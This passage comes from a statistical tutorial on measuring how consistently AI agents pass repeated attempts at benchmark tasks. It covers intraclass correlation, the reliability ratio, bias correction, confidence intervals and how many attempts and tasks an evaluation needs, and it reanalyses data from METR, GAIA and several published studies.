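and converting to the reliability ratio gives

λ = 1/(α + β)

The success rates cluster more tightly around the mean as the sum α + β grows, and λ is the reciprocal of that sum. If the sum is below 1, both parameters are below 1 and the distribution is U-shaped, with most tasks near a success rate of 0 or 1. Under this model, an ICC above 0.5 (a ratio above 1) therefore means a U-shaped distribution. A flat distribution, with every success rate equally common, has α = β = 1 and an ICC of one third.

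For the two agents with 73% accuracy, the model gives the following.

| | ICC 0.66 | ICC 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 0.38 and 0.14 | 1.70 and 0.63 |
| Tasks with a success rate above 90% | 57% | 33% |
| Tasks between 10% and 90% | 31% | 66% |
| Tasks below 10% | 12% | 1% |
| All five attempts pass (pass^5) | 58% | 40% |
| All five attempts fail | 14% | 4% |

The steadier agent's curve is a lopsided U, with a tall peak at 1 and a lower one at 0. The noisier agent's curve starts at zero and climbs toward 1. The noisier agent has almost no tasks it nearly always fails, but it is dependable on only a third of all tasks.

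The pass^5 figures are the product of (α + j)/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to 4. Replacing α with β in the numerator gives the chance that all five attempts fail. Bay and Yearick show that the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks in proportion to k^(−α) when k is large. At that point, halving the share of unsolved tasks takes about 1.5 times as many attempts for the noisier agent and more than six times as many for the steadier one.

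Zhou and colleagues' data fit a strongly U-shaped spread. Every α and β they fitted was below 1, and on average 79.7% of problems ended the same way in all five runs. To test the fit, they estimated α and β for each language model on half of the problems and predicted what share of the other half it would pass on all five runs. The typical error was 7.9 percentage points, no better than carrying over the share observed in the first half (7.7 points), because two halves of about 50 problems differ considerably by chance. Averaged over 50 random splits, the error fell to 1.6 points, whereas assuming the same success rate for every problem gave an error of about 34 points. The beta shape therefore seems close enough to predict repeated success without much systematic bias, at least for single answers to programming problems. The predictions can still be wrong if the set of tasks is small or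 unrepresentative.

### Agents that almost always pass

An agent that passes every attempt has no defined ICC, as the previous section showed. An agent that passes each task 99% of the time has an ICC of 0, because its success rate is the same on every task. Its within-task variance is only 0.0099, and two attempts at the same task have the same result about 98% of the time. The coin-flip agent also has an ICC of 0, but two of its attempts at the same task have the same result only half the time.

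An agent that always passes 99 tasks out of 100 and always fails the last one also has an accuracy of 99%, but its ICC is 1 and its attempts at each task always agree. At this accuracy, increasing the ICC from 0 to 1 raises agreement by 2 percentage points.

On a small benchmark, very high accuracy can also cap the ICC. With 50 tasks and 99% accuracy, an agent fails an average of 0.5 tasks per full run. The between-task variance is largest when one task has a success rate of 50% and the other 49 have a rate of 100%. Even then, it is only 0.0049 of a total variance of 0.0099, so the ICC cannot exceed about 0.49.

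Chance can also determine whether an ICC can be calculated at all. If an agent passes each of 50 tasks 99% of the time and makes five attempts at each, there is an 8% chance that all 250 attempts succeed. The evaluator would then have no ICC to report, even though the same agent could produce one if the experiment were repeated.

Bay and Yearick caution that the usual estimate of the ICC can be small or negative when a benchmark has many problems that are always or never solved, and they recommend setting negative values to zero. The caution applies when nearly all the problems are always solved or nearly all are never solved. When the problems are split between always solved and never solved, as for the steady agent, the ICC is close to 1. When accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, the disagreement rate is easier to interpret than either the ICC or the reliability ratio.

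### Why the log-odds scale gives a different ICC

Statistical software often models pass-or-fail outcomes on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one of 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. A logistic model gives each task a random effect on this scale, with variance σ_U². *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* states the corresponding ICC as

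ρ_L = σ_U² / (σ_U² + π²/3)

where π is the mathematical constant. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, explain where the second term comes from. The model can treat each outcome as the result of a hidden continuous score that either does or does not cross a threshold. The noise in that hidden score follows a logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. This noise term is the same for every agent, whereas the noise in actual passes and failures shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%.

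Suppose an agent passes half the tasks on one benchmark 50% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. On an easier benchmark, the rates for the two halves are 90% and 98.8%. The odds of success differ by a factor of nine between the halves of each benchmark (1 and 9 on the first, 9 and 81 on the second), so the variance of the log-odds is 1.21 and ρ_L is 0.27 on both. The ICC, which is calculated on the probability scale, is 0.19 on the first and 0.04 on the second.

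The formulas for disagreement and pass^2 work only with the ICC on the probability scale. On the second benchmark, using the log-odds ICC of 0.27 would give a disagreement rate of 7.7% instead of the correct 10.2%. Martin and colleagues give a similar warning about sample-size calculations for medical trials, and note that packages such as Stata report the log-odds version after fitting a logistic model.

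Converting one ICC into the other also requires the overall success rate. An analyst can average the success rates implied by the logistic model to get μ, average their squares to get pass^2, and compute (pass^2 − μ²)/[μ(1 − μ)].

### Unanimous runs in METR's data

METR, a research nonprofit, rates AI systems by their time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long a human professional needs, that a system completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They grouped each system's runs on each task and found that 83% of these groups were all passes or all failures. A model with independent runs predicted about 60%.

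That model estimates each system's success rate on a task from human time alone and treats all runs as independent given that time. A system therefore gets the same estimated success rate on every one-hour task. Suppose a system always passes half of the one-hour tasks and always fails the other half. The model would assign a 50% success rate to all of them, which implies that five runs on the same task would all agree only 6% of the time, although they would actually agree every time.

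The gap between 60% and 83% is thus good evidence that tasks of the same human length differ greatly in difficulty for a given AI system, but it does not show that one run influences another. The 83% cannot be converted directly into an ICC, because unanimity also depends on accuracy and on the number of runs in each set. A set with a single run is always unanimous, and each additional run is another chance for the results to differ.

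Zhao looked for a direct connection between runs by sorting METR's data into batches, starting a new batch wherever there was an hour's gap between start times. If conditions at a particular time affected all the runs in a batch, two runs from the same batch should agree more often than two from different batches. The estimated extra correlation was −0.037 in the newer of two data releases (95% interval −0.182 to 0.087) and 0.008 in the older one. But the test is weak, detecting a true extra correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time in simulations.

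Bay and Yearick obtained a much sharper result from five separate sessions in which a small Llama model answered 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. The problems' success rates barely changed between sessions, and the correlation due to the session was about 0.0007. The model used no tools or websites that could change between sessions, so the finding may not carry over to agents.

### Overdispersion after accounting for difficulty

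Pass-or-fail results are overdispersed if the number of passes varies more than a binomial model allows. Nguyen and Fithian's second model accounts for this. It estimates a difficulty for every task and lets each system's success rate on a task vary around the rate predicted from that difficulty. The variation follows a beta distribution, and one correlation parameter, shared by all systems, sets its size. The model gives sets with many runs less weight than a binomial model would, because repeated runs of one system on one task carry partly redundant information.

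Nguyen and Fithian write this parameter as ρ. It measures how alike two runs are after the model has accounted for the task's difficulty. An agent's ICC is a different quantity because it includes differences in difficulty as between-task variance, so their parameter can be low even when the ICC is high.

*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, ICML 2026) takes a similar approach, adding a single overdispersion parameter to a Rasch model of agents' abilities and tasks' difficulties. The parameter markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, and on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark. It hardly changed how the agents ranked, but it showed that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty in their scores.

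*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rediscover known security flaws, found the same pattern. Its Rasch model with a beta-binomial spread scored 155 points higher (standard error 21) than the plain binomial version on an estimate of how well each would predict new data. Letting flaws differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones brought no improvement.

Better fits like these do not show what causes the extra spread. An agent may be unusually good or bad at a particular task, beyond what its general ability and the task's difficulty would predict, or an outside disturbance may have affected several attempts at once. Both make the results of repeated attempts more alike. An evaluator can tell them apart only by spreading the attempts over different times or sessions, as in the comparisons by Zhao and by Bay and Yearick.

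### The outcome consistency score

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a more direct measure of whether an agent repeats its results. Their outcome consistency score starts from each task's observed success rate, p̂, over K attempts. The preprint of February 2026 and Princeton University's *Methodology* page for the project give the score for one task as

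1 − (sample variance) / [p̂(1 − p̂) + ε]

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, this formula does not measure degrees of consistency. The sample variance, which divides by K − 1, always equals p̂(1 − p̂) multiplied by K/(K − 1). If a task has both passes and failures, p̂(1 − p̂) cancels and the score is −1/(K − 1), or −0.25 for five attempts. The method described on the methodology page then raises negative scores to 0, so four passes out of five and three out of five both score 0. If all attempts agree, the variance is zero and the score is 1. The average over tasks is therefore the share of tasks with unanimous results.

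The current version of the paper corrects this, and its acknowledgements thank four readers for spotting the mistake. It divides p̂(1 − p̂) by 0.25, the largest variance a pass-or-fail score can have, so the score for each task becomes

1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) = (2p̂ − 1)²

Five passes out of five now score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. With enough attempts, the average over tasks approaches

1 − 4μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)

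which is 1 minus twice the disagreement rate. For the two agents with 73% accuracy, the limits are 0.73 and 0.45.

With few attempts, the score is too high on average because the mean of p̂(1 − p̂) is only (K − 1)/K times the true p(1 − p). That factor is 0.8 for the five attempts that Rabanser and colleagues use. The coin-flip agent would therefore score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and the two agents with 73% accuracy would score about 0.79 and 0.56. Scores from experiments with different numbers of attempts are not directly comparable.

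The score is normalized by 0.25, which is the maximum possible variance only at an accuracy of 50%. The paper describes it as the maximum "at a given accuracy level", and normalizing by that maximum would separate consistency from capability. With 0.25, an agent with an accuracy of 95% or 5% cannot have a long-run score below 0.81. Dividing the average within-task variance by μ(1 − μ), the maximum at the agent's own accuracy, would give 1 − σ_W²/[μ(1 − μ)], which is exactly the ICC.

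Rabanser and colleagues find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. For outcome consistency, the dependence on accuracy may partly explain the finding, because a weak model that fails nearly every task gets a high score for failing every time.

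## Estimating the two measures from a limited number of attempts

The formulas so far use each task's true success rate, which nobody can observe. An evaluator has only a count of passes for each task, and attempt-to-attempt noise affects those counts. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) estimates how much of the spread between tasks comes from this noise and subtracts it.

### Analysis of variance on four tasks

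Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of four tasks and passes 4, 3, 1 and 0 of them.

| Task | Passes | Task average | Squared distance from the overall mean | Sum of squares within the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All | 8 of 16 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.5 |

The last column measures noise. On task 2, the three passes are each 0.25 above the task's average and the fail is 0.75 below it, so the squared distances add up to 3 × 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.75. To turn the column's total of 1.5 into a variance, we divide by the degrees of freedom, the number of distances that can vary independently. A task's four distances from its average must sum to zero, so only three can vary independently, which gives 12 degrees of freedom across the four tasks. The *within-task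 mean square* is 1.5 / 12 = 0.125, and it estimates σ_W² directly.

To calculate the *between-task mean square*, we first add up the squared distances of the task averages from the overall average, which gives 0.625. We then multiply by the four attempts per task and divide by the 4 − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom, which gives 2.5 / 3 = 0.833.

This figure mixes the two variances. The average of k attempts at a task equals the task's success rate plus the average of k noise terms, and averaging k independent terms divides their variance by k. The observed task averages therefore have a variance of σ_B² + σ_W²/k. The between-task mean square is k times their observed variance, so its expected value is kσ_B² + σ_W². Subtracting the within-task mean square and dividing by k leaves the corrected estimate:

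σ_B² = (0.833 − 0.125) / 4 = 0.177

The ICC is then 0.177 / (0.177 + 0.125) = 0.59, and the reliability ratio is 0.177 / 0.125 = 1.42. Both follow from F, the between-task mean square divided by the within-task one:

λ = (F − 1) / k

ρ = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

Here F is 6.67. Statisticians call this approach the method of moments, because it sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves for the variances. *Reliability*, a chapter of an online textbook from Stanford's AIMS Lab, points out that the method does not maximize a likelihood or assume a prior, so it takes little computation but is crude. The variance estimates do not require normally distributed scores, although the confidence intervals below do.

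The two variances in the example add up to 0.302, more than the maximum of 0.25 for pass-or-fail scores. As with GPT-4.1's variances in the previous section, the excess comes from dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This choice matters with four tasks, but with 100 tasks it changes the between-task mean square by only 1%.

### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

Using the variance of the observed task averages as σ_B² makes both measures too high. In the example, that variance is 0.625 / 3 = 0.208, which gives an ICC of 0.625 instead of 0.59 and a reliability ratio of 1.67 instead of 1.42.

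The shortcut leaves the term σ_W²/k in the between-task variance. Dividing by σ_W² shows the effect on the ratio:

(σ_B² + σ_W²/k) / σ_W² = λ + 1/k

The plug-in ratio is therefore too high by about 1/k. If every task has the same number of attempts, it exceeds the corrected ratio by exactly 1/k on any set of results, as here, where 1.67 − 1.42 = 1/4. For the ICC, the excess is

(1 − ρ)² / (k + 1 − ρ)

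so it is largest for noisy agents with few attempts. The coin-flip agent has a true ICC of 0. On a large benchmark, its plug-in ICC would be close to 0.33 with two attempts per task and 0.17 with five, and an evaluator could mistake pure noise for differences in difficulty.

The bias matters much less when the ICC is high. Zhou and colleagues subtract the noise term in their study of programming problems. For GPT-4.1, with five runs per problem, this lowers the ICC only from 0.785 to 0.776.

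The Stanford chapter derives the same inflation for models' abilities, each estimated from the model's answers to many test questions. Estimation errors make the abilities look more spread out than they are, and the correction is again to subtract the average error variance. Making the test longer reduces this bias. For tasks, the bias shrinks with more attempts per task but not with more tasks.

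If an analyst also mistakenly divides the sum of squared deviations within each task by k instead of k − 1, the estimated noise in the example falls from 0.125 to 0.094, and the plug-in ratio rises further, to 2.22. With two attempts per task, this mistake halves the estimated noise. Many spreadsheets offer both versions of the variance under similar names.

### The convergence table recalculated

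Mustahsan and colleagues calculated the ICC of two models on the three difficulty levels of GAIA, using between 2 and 64 attempts per question. In all six combinations of model and level, the ICC falls as the number of attempts increases. For GPT-4o on Level 3, for example, it falls from 0.428 with two attempts to 0.304 with 64. Some fall is inevitable because their equation 7 uses the plug-in form, which defines the between-task variance as the variance of the task averages.

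The expected fall is easy to calculate, though the paper does not do so. GPT-5 has an ICC of 0.629 on Level 3 with 64 attempts, which is a ratio of 1.695. Subtracting 1/64 removes the remaining bias and leaves 1.680. Adding 1/2 gives an expected plug-in ratio of 2.180 for two attempts, which converts to an ICC of 0.686, the same as the reported value. The table below repeats this calculation for every series, and its last two columns apply the correction to the published values.

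| Model and level | Reported, 64 attempts | Predicted, 2 attempts | Reported, 2 attempts | Corrected, 2 attempts | Corrected, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Level 1 | 0.561 | 0.638 | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.558 |
| GPT-5, Level 1 | 0.774 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o, Level 2 | 0.662 | 0.710 | 0.706 | 0.655 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5, Level 2 | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.745 | 0.744 |
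| GPT-4o, Level 3 | 0.304 | 0.479 | 0.428 | 0.199 | 0.296 |
| GPT-5, Level 3 | 0.629 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.628 | 0.627 |

In five of the six series, the prediction is within about 0.01 of the reported value, and it stays that close at 4, 8, 16 and 32 attempts. This match suggests that the two-attempt values are averages over many pairs of attempts, because the value from a single pair would differ more from the prediction by chance.

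The exception, GPT-4o on Level 3, has the least data. The level has only 26 questions and GPT-4o's accuracy on them is 6.6%, so two attempts at each question produce three or four passes in total. An ICC estimated from so few passes is erratic, and the average of such ratios may not equal the ratio of the averages. The gap shrinks quickly with more attempts. The predicted and reported values are 0.402 and 0.382 at four attempts, and 0.326 and 0.322 at 16.

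Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the fall to "regression to the mean" and explain that estimates from a few attempts overstate the variance between questions. They are right that these estimates are too high, and the name is reasonable, since a question passed on both of two attempts will usually have a lower pass rate over 64. But they treat more attempts as the only way to correct the overestimate, and conclude that the ICC converges after 8 to 16 attempts on structured tasks and needs at least 32 on complex reasoning.

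Those numbers mostly reflect how fast the 1/k term in the plug-in bias shrinks. For the bias to fall below 0.01, GPT-5 on Level 1 needs 5 attempts, GPT-4o on Level 2 needs 12, and GPT-4o on Level 3 needs 49. The number needed depends on the ICC, not on task complexity, so GPT-5 on the hardest level needs 14 attempts, fewer than the 20 that GPT-4o needs on the easiest. After the correction, five of the six series have nearly the same ICC with two attempts as with 64. The table is therefore not good evidence for a minimum of 8, 16 or 32 attempts, although extra attempts still make an estimate more precise.

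The corrected estimate still has some bias. Subtraction makes the estimate of σ_B² correct on average, but a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Under the normal model, F is too high on average by a factor of d / (d − 2), where d is the within-task degrees of freedom. The excess is 20% in the four-task example and 4% for 50 tasks with two attempts each. *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient* (2012) proposes a further adjustment for designs with equal numbers of attempts. On a benchmark of ordinary size, the bias is small compared with the uncertainty of the estimate even without this adjustment.

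### Confidence intervals

If the task effects and the noise are normally distributed, an exact interval is available. The quantity F / (1 + kλ) then follows a known distribution, the F distribution with n − 1 and n(k − 1) degrees of freedom. In the example these are 3 and 12, and 95% of the distribution lies between 0.0698 and 4.47. The limits for λ are therefore

lower limit = (6.67 / 4.47 − 1) / 4 = 0.12

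upper limit = (6.67 / 0.0698 − 1) / 4 ≈ 24

Converting them gives an interval for the ICC of 0.11 to 0.96, so we can learn almost nothing from four tasks except that they differ somewhat. The upper limit for λ is nearly 200 times the lower limit, so a λ of 1.42 published without an interval would look far more informative than it is.

*Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* lists this as the Searle method, alongside the simpler Wald method, which takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. According to the review, Wald intervals can perform poorly when the ICC is close to 0 or 1, because the estimates then have a skewed distribution. In the example, the standard error is about 0.27, and the Wald interval runs from 0.06 to 1.11, even though the ICC cannot exceed 1.

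The usual approximation for that standard error is the square root of

2(1 − ρ)²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]² / [k(k − 1)(n − 1)]

Mustahsan and colleagues print a different formula, whose denominator also contains F². For 50 tasks, 64 attempts and an ICC of 0.65, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.0004, while the usual one gives 0.047. The smaller figure cannot be right, because another sample of 50 tasks would have a different mix of difficulties. Anyone who relies on it will wrongly think they have met the paper's target of 0.03.

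Pass-or-fail scores are not normally distributed, and the exact interval can be too narrow for them. The alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the tasks. The analyst draws n tasks at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, keeps every attempt at each task drawn, and computes the ICC for the new set. The analyst repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

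Zhou and colleagues did this 2,000 times for each of their 16 models. GPT-4.1 has an ICC of 0.78, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.86. Applying the F formula to the same variances gives 0.72 to 0.83, only about two thirds as wide. The difference probably comes mainly from the noise estimate. The normal model assumes that all 99 problems are equally noisy, which gives a narrow range for the noise, 0.048 to 0.063. But most problems ended the same way in all five runs, so only a minority provide any information about noise. Resampling accounts for this and gives a wider range, 0.033 to 0.077.

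Resampling to get an interval for the ICC should keep each task's attempts together. Resampling attempts within each task would duplicate some of them, and because duplicates have identical outcomes, the apparent noise would fall. With three attempts per task, it would fall by a third on average.

No method, including resampling, can get a useful interval from four tasks. In the four-task example, 16 of the 256 possible draws contain only tasks 1 and 4, which have no noise. Two of these draws repeat a single task four times, which leaves the ICC undefined, and the other 14 give an ICC of 1. Those 14 are more than 2.5% of all draws, so the upper limit of the 95% interval is 1 for the ICC and infinity for λ.

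Even with 99 problems, λ is hard to estimate precisely when it is large. Gemini 3 Flash's ICC of 0.59 has an interval of 0.44 to 0.71, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.8 to 2.4. Qwen-Turbo's ICC of 0.95 has a much narrower interval, 0.90 to 0.99, but the corresponding range for λ is 9 to 99.

### Why more attempts do not make up for few tasks

More attempts per task give a more precise estimate of how often the agent passes each task, but not of how it would do on tasks outside the sample. With only four tasks, the estimate of between-task variance has three degrees of freedom, no matter how many times the agent attempts each one.

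In the next table, the estimates stay at an ICC of 0.59 and a ratio of 1.42, and only the design changes. The intervals use the normal model, so they are probably too narrow for pass-or-fail scores.

| Design | Interval for the ICC | Interval for the reliability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks, 4 attempts each | 0.11 to 0.96 | 0.12 to 24 |
| 4 tasks, unlimited attempts | 0.31 to 0.95 | 0.45 to 20 |
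| 50 tasks, 2 attempts each | 0.37 to 0.74 | 0.59 to 2.9 |
| 50 tasks, 4 attempts each | 0.45 to 0.71 | 0.83 to 2.5 |
| 50 tasks, unlimited attempts | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.99 to 2.2 |

Fifty tasks with two attempts each give a much narrower interval than four tasks with any number of attempts. More attempts still help with 50 tasks, where going from two attempts to unlimited attempts would cut the interval's width by about half. *Intraclass correlation*, a 2019 tutorial, also reports simulations with a true ICC of 0.5 in which the estimates become less scattered as the number of subjects or the number of measurements per subject increases.

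To test how accurately a few runs can estimate the ICC, Zhou and colleagues split their problems into two random halves, estimated the ICC on one half from two to five runs, and compared it with the ICC of the other half. The typical error was 0.10 or 0.11 with two runs and 0.08 with all five. They regard 0.08 as the lowest error this comparison can reach, because it comes from the difference between two sets of about 50 problems.

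An evaluator who only wants to describe how an agent behaves on one fixed set of tasks can make the estimate as precise as desired by running more attempts, because the tasks are not a sample. But most people who quote an ICC want it to describe the agent on similar tasks in general, and then the number of tasks limits the estimate's precision.

### Negative estimates

The corrected estimate of σ_B² is negative whenever the between-task mean square is smaller than the within-task mean square. Suppose an agent passes exactly two of its four attempts at each of four tasks. The task averages are identical, so the between-task mean square is 0. The within-task mean square is 4 / 12 = 0.333, so the estimate of σ_B² is (0 − 0.333) / 4 = −0.083. The estimated ICC is −0.33.

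The calculation is correct, and the estimate is negative by chance. Noise alone gives the task averages an expected variance of 0.083, but here they were all equal. For an agent whose true ICC is 0, the estimate is negative about half the time, and these negative values balance the positive ones. With k attempts, the lowest possible estimate is −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two attempts.

Bay and Yearick's advice to set negative values to zero makes sense for a single published figure, because a variance cannot be negative, but averages should use the original values. If an evaluator estimates the ICC for each of ten coin-flip agents and raises the negative estimates to zero, the group's mean ICC will be above zero even though no agent's true ICC is.

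Negative estimates are rare on benchmarks with a wide range of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found none among their 16 models. When they drew random subsets of 30 problems, the estimate of σ_B² was zero or negative in 0.6% of draws, which left any quantity that divides by it undefined.

### Ratios that become infinite

If all attempts at each task have the same outcome, the within-task mean square is 0. If the agent also passes some tasks and fails others, the estimated ICC is 1 and the estimated ratio is infinite. The true noise may still be well above zero, especially with only two attempts per task.

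A lower limit is more useful here than an estimate. Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks twice, passing 25 of them both times and failing the other 25 both times. If the true disagreement rate were 5.8%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no disagreement in 50 pairs. At 50% accuracy, that rate corresponds to an ICC of 0.88 and a ratio of 7.6. The evaluator can therefore report, with 95% confidence, an ICC of at least 0.88 and a ratio of at least 7.6, instead of estimates of 1 and infinity.

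Perfect agreement can also be a sign of a faulty experiment. If a provider stores an answer and returns it for every repeated request, the attempts will agree however random the model is. Zhou and colleagues note that this would produce a within-task variance near 0 and an ICC near 1. Only Qwen-Turbo comes close to those values in their data. They could not rule out stored answers, because their test compares the five runs with each other and cannot detect a problem that affects them all equally.

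### Why one attempt is not enough

With one attempt per task, every score equals its task's average. The within-task sum of squares and its degrees of freedom are both 0, so the within-task mean square is 0/0, which is undefined. We can estimate the total variance from the accuracy of a single full run, but not how much of that variance comes from differences between tasks and how much from noise.

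Testing many agents once each still leaves part of an agent's task effect mixed with its noise. A task that most agents fail is evidently hard, but a particular agent may be unusually good at it. The Stanford chapter explains that with one response per agent and task, such a strength can't be separated from luck.

Repeating a random selection of tasks, rather than the whole benchmark, is enough to estimate σ_W², although tasks attempted only once contribute nothing to that estimate. Favoring tasks the agent failed the first time would give a misleading estimate, because these tasks may be more or less noisy than the rest.

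### Unequal attempts and partial scores

Crashes and time limits often leave some tasks with fewer attempts than others. The within-task mean square still works if we add up the squares within all tasks and divide by the total number of attempts minus the number of tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues pool the noise in this way, which gives more weight to tasks with more attempts. In the formula for σ_B², an adjusted number of attempts replaces k:

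k₀ = (N − Σk_i² / N) / (n − 1)

where k_i is the number of attempts at task i and N is their total. For three tasks with five attempts and one with two, k₀ is 4.12, slightly below the average of 4.25.

How the evaluator treats missing attempts matters more than this adjustment. Mustahsan and colleagues count a timeout as a failure, so timeouts contribute to the measured noise. If the evaluator drops timeouts instead, the estimate covers only the attempts that finished, and an agent that often runs out of time may look more consistent than it is in use.

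The same method also works for scores with partial credit, but one very low score can dominate the noise estimate for a whole benchmark. Suppose four attempts at a task score 0.70 and a fifth scores −1. The sample variance is 0.578, more than 200 times the variance of a task whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* had this problem with agent configurations in place of tasks, so it also reports a second ICC that includes only runs that scored clearly better than a trivial answer. Across three science tasks combined, this raised the ICC from 0.39 to 0.46. On a fourth task, a set of astronomy questions, it lowered the ICC from 0.29 to 0.07, because the remaining runs nearly all used the same specialist model and the configurations scored almost alike. Much of the difference between configurations had come from the bad runs. Reporting both values is sensible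 because selecting runs by their results can itself bias the variances.

### ICC(1,1) and the consistency form

So far every calculation has used ICC(1,1), which ignores the order of the attempts. Another common version, the consistency form ICC(C,1), assumes that the first attempts at all tasks belong to one full run, the second attempts to another, and so on. It removes differences between the averages of these runs before measuring the noise:

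ICC(C,1) = (MS_task − MS_error) / (MS_task + (k − 1)MS_error)

MS_task is the between-task mean square, as before. MS_error is the mean square of what remains after removing both the task averages and the run averages, with (n − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom.

In the four-task example, suppose the agent's only failure on task 2 came in the fourth run and its only pass on task 3 came in the first. The four runs then have 3, 2, 2 and 1 passes. Differences between runs account for 0.5 of the 1.5 within-task sum of squares, so MS_error is 1.0 / 9 = 0.111 and ICC(C,1) is 0.62. If the pass on task 3 came in the fourth run instead, every run would have two passes. The full 1.5 would remain, so MS_error would be 1.5 / 9 = 0.167 and ICC(C,1) would be 0.50. ICC(1,1) is 0.59 in both cases.

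The consistency form is therefore appropriate only if the runs are real units, such as different days. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the same tasks are always the hard ones can then ignore the effect of a day with slow servers. Slow days do affect users, so a measure of what users experience should count that effect as noise. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (2025) makes the same distinction in medical measurement, where the choice depends on whether systematic differences between raters matter. It reserves the one-way model for repeats that are interchangeable or come from different raters for each participant.

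Attempts are often interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues sent their five runs as separate requests in one batch, so the run number is only a label. Pass rates by run number differed by at most 0.8 percentage points under the more detailed prompt, no more than chance would produce. In such cases ICC(C,1) depends on arbitrary labels, so ICC(1,1) is the better choice.

ICC(1,1) and ICC(C,1) are nearly equal on a benchmark with many tasks and no large shifts between runs. *PhysDesignBench* reports an ICC(C,1) of 0.93 for three runs of Sonnet 5.5 on 26 tasks, and calculating ICC(1,1) from its published scores also gives 0.93.

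Statistical software often prints several ICCs, including ICC(1,k), which measures the reliability of the average of k attempts. In the four-task example, ICC(1,k) is 1 − 1/F = 0.85, while the single-attempt ICC is 0.59. Reporting 0.85 as the single-attempt ICC would make the agent seem much steadier than it is.

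## How many attempts and how many tasks

An evaluator who has estimated the two variances can use them to decide how to allocate a limited number of attempts. Telling a given set of groups apart by their averages (for example, to find out which tasks an agent can do) takes more attempts per group. If the goal is to estimate an agent's accuracy on a whole kind of work, adding tasks usually helps far more than repeating the same ones.

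### Telling groups apart by their averages

Averaging k attempts leaves the true differences between groups unchanged and divides the noise variance by k. The reliability ratio of the averages is therefore

λ_k = σ_B² / (σ_W²/k) = kλ

Converting this ratio to an ICC gives kλ/(1 + kλ). Substituting λ = ρ/(1 − ρ) then gives

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910 to predict how a test's reliability changes with its length. The ratio form is easier to use, because doubling the attempts doubles the ratio. If a single attempt has a ratio of 1, two, four and eight attempts have ratios of 2, 4 and 8, and reliabilities of 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89.

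A target reliability R requires a ratio of R/(1 − R), so the number of attempts needed is

k = [R/(1 − R)] / λ

A target of 0.8 requires a ratio of 4, and a target of 0.9 requires a ratio of 9. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which GAIA questions a model can answer, with a reliability of 0.8. GPT-5 on Level 1 has a corrected ICC of 0.773, or a ratio of 3.4, so two attempts per question are enough. GPT-4o on Level 3 has a corrected ICC of 0.296, or a ratio of 0.42, so it needs ten. (The plug-in estimate would make these numbers too low, because it overstates λ.)

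The formula can also be used to find the reliability of a single attempt from that of an average. If the average of two attempts has a reliability of 0.80, its ratio is 4, so a single attempt has a ratio of 2 and a reliability of 0.67. *Measured or Real?* points out that a correction for noise must use the reliability that matches the data. In this example, that is 0.67 for a correlation between single-attempt scores and 0.80 for one between two-attempt averages.

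Even at a reliability of 0.8, some pairs of groups are hard to tell apart. If the true averages and the noise are both normally distributed, two randomly chosen groups are ranked correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√ρ_k)/π. This probability is 75% at a reliability of 0.5, 85% at 0.8 and 90% at 0.9.

### Five attempts with each of 432 configurations

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann and colleagues use these formulas to decide how many times to repeat an experiment. They group results by agent configuration, not by task, so a high ICC means that configurations score differently on the same task.

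In each of their four tasks, a coding agent has access to specialist scientific models and must decide which to use and how. The tasks are estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, answering astronomy questions, recognizing promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts) and predicting how RNA molecules fold. The researchers varied five things:

- how much they told the agent about the task (four levels)
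- whether the agent wrote out its reasoning and kept it (three)
- how strongly the prompt asked it to check its answer (four)
- the time limit (three)
- the size of the language model (three)

Combining the levels in every possible way gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. Each made five attempts at each task, for 8,640 attempts in all.

Some attempts ran out of time and received no score, and others did no better than a trivial answer. To separate these from genuine attempts, the researchers set a "hurdle" for each task, which an attempt clears if it beats the trivial answer's score by a fixed margin. The redshift task is scored by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average, and its hurdle is 0.25. The second ICC described in the previous section covers only the attempts that clear the hurdle.

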